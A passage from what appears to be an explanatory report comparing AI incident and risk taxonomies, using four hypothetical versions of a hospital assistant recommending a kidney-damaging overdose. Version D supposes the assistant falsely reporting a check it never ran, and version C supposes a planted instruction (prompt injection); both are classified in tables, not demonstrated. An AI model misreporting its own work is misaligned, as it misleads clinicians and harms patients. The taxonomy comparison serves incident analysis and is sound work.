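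For most hospitals, it seems good enough to take a simpler approach and agree on a short list of facts to record: what the assistant read, what it displayed, what it had been rewarded for, whether anyone interfered, and what happened to the patient. Specialists could then add labels from whichever taxonomies they need. If a taxonomy changed, they could revise the labels without investigating the overdose again. MIT's scheme would be a sensible shared taxonomy for comparing hospitals and noticing missing subjects, and the more specialised schemes would guide repairs.

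### The four overdoses under each scheme

Suppose the overdose seriously damages a patient's kidneys in all four versions. Several schemes then give all four the same main label:

| Scheme | Label for versions A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Harm from a hazard |
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal harm: diminished health and well-being |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Tangible harm to physical health |
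| Abercrombie and colleagues | Physical harm |
| Khan and Prithula | Physical or medical harm |
| OECD | Serious AI incident |
| AI Incident Database | Incident |
| EU AI Act, definition | Serious incident |
| MLCommons, tested categories | None |

Other schemes separate at least some of the versions. MIT's labels for causes depend on how someone describes the event. "The developers rewarded speed" suggests a human cause before deployment, while "the assistant recommended an overdose" suggests an AI cause after deployment, and both descriptions fit version A. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, so either label would follow their rules. Where a scheme allows a choice, the table below uses the earliest cause in each version's description. It omits schemes that sort research topics or development tasks because they do not classify events.

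| Scheme | A: the reward ignores drug interactions | B: a new clinic writes percentages | C: somebody plants an instruction | D: the assistant falsely reports a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, causes | Human, unintentional, before deployment | Human or AI, unintentional, before or after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human or AI, probably unintentional, before or after deployment |
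| MIT, domains | System safety: conflict with human goals, or lack of capability | System safety: lack of capability or robustness | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | False or misleading information, or conflict with human goals |
| Avižienis and colleagues | Nonmalicious development fault | Nonmalicious development fault | Malicious interaction fault | Nonmalicious development fault |
| Car industry standards | Insufficient specification | Performance limit, or insufficient specification | Cybersecurity | Performance limit |
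| Scott and Yampolskiy, intent | Negligence or accident | Negligence or accident | Intended | Negligence or accident |
| NIST, 2025 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Integrity violation | Outside its scope |
| MITRE ATLAS | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Reconnaissance, initial access and impact | Outside its scope |
| OWASP | Misinformation | Misinformation | Prompt injection, and misinformation | Misinformation |
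| Amodei and colleagues | Wrong objective | Distributional shift | Outside its scope | Possibly scalable oversight |
| Leike and colleagues | Specification | Robustness | Robustness | Disputed |
| Ortega and Maini | Specification | Robustness | Robustness | Assurance, among others |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Unintended | Unintended | Intentional | Unintended |
| SEMA | Accidental harm by the system | Accidental harm by the system | Malicious harm to the system, then harm by it | Accidental harm by the system |
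| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | By mistake, before or after deployment | On purpose, after deployment | By mistake, before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Mistake | Mistake | Closest to misuse | Mistake, or misalignment if it knew |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunction | Malfunction | Closest to malicious use | Malfunction |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation harm | Misinformation harm | Malicious use | Misinformation harm |
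| Jiao and colleagues, failures, if the patient is a child | Reliability failure | Reliability failure | Malicious use | Fabrication, or reliability failure |
| Rowe and colleagues | Hallucinations, fabrications and inaccuracies | Calculation error | Prompt injection | Calculation error, and failure to use a tool |
| California and New York | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Open to argument | Probably not covered |
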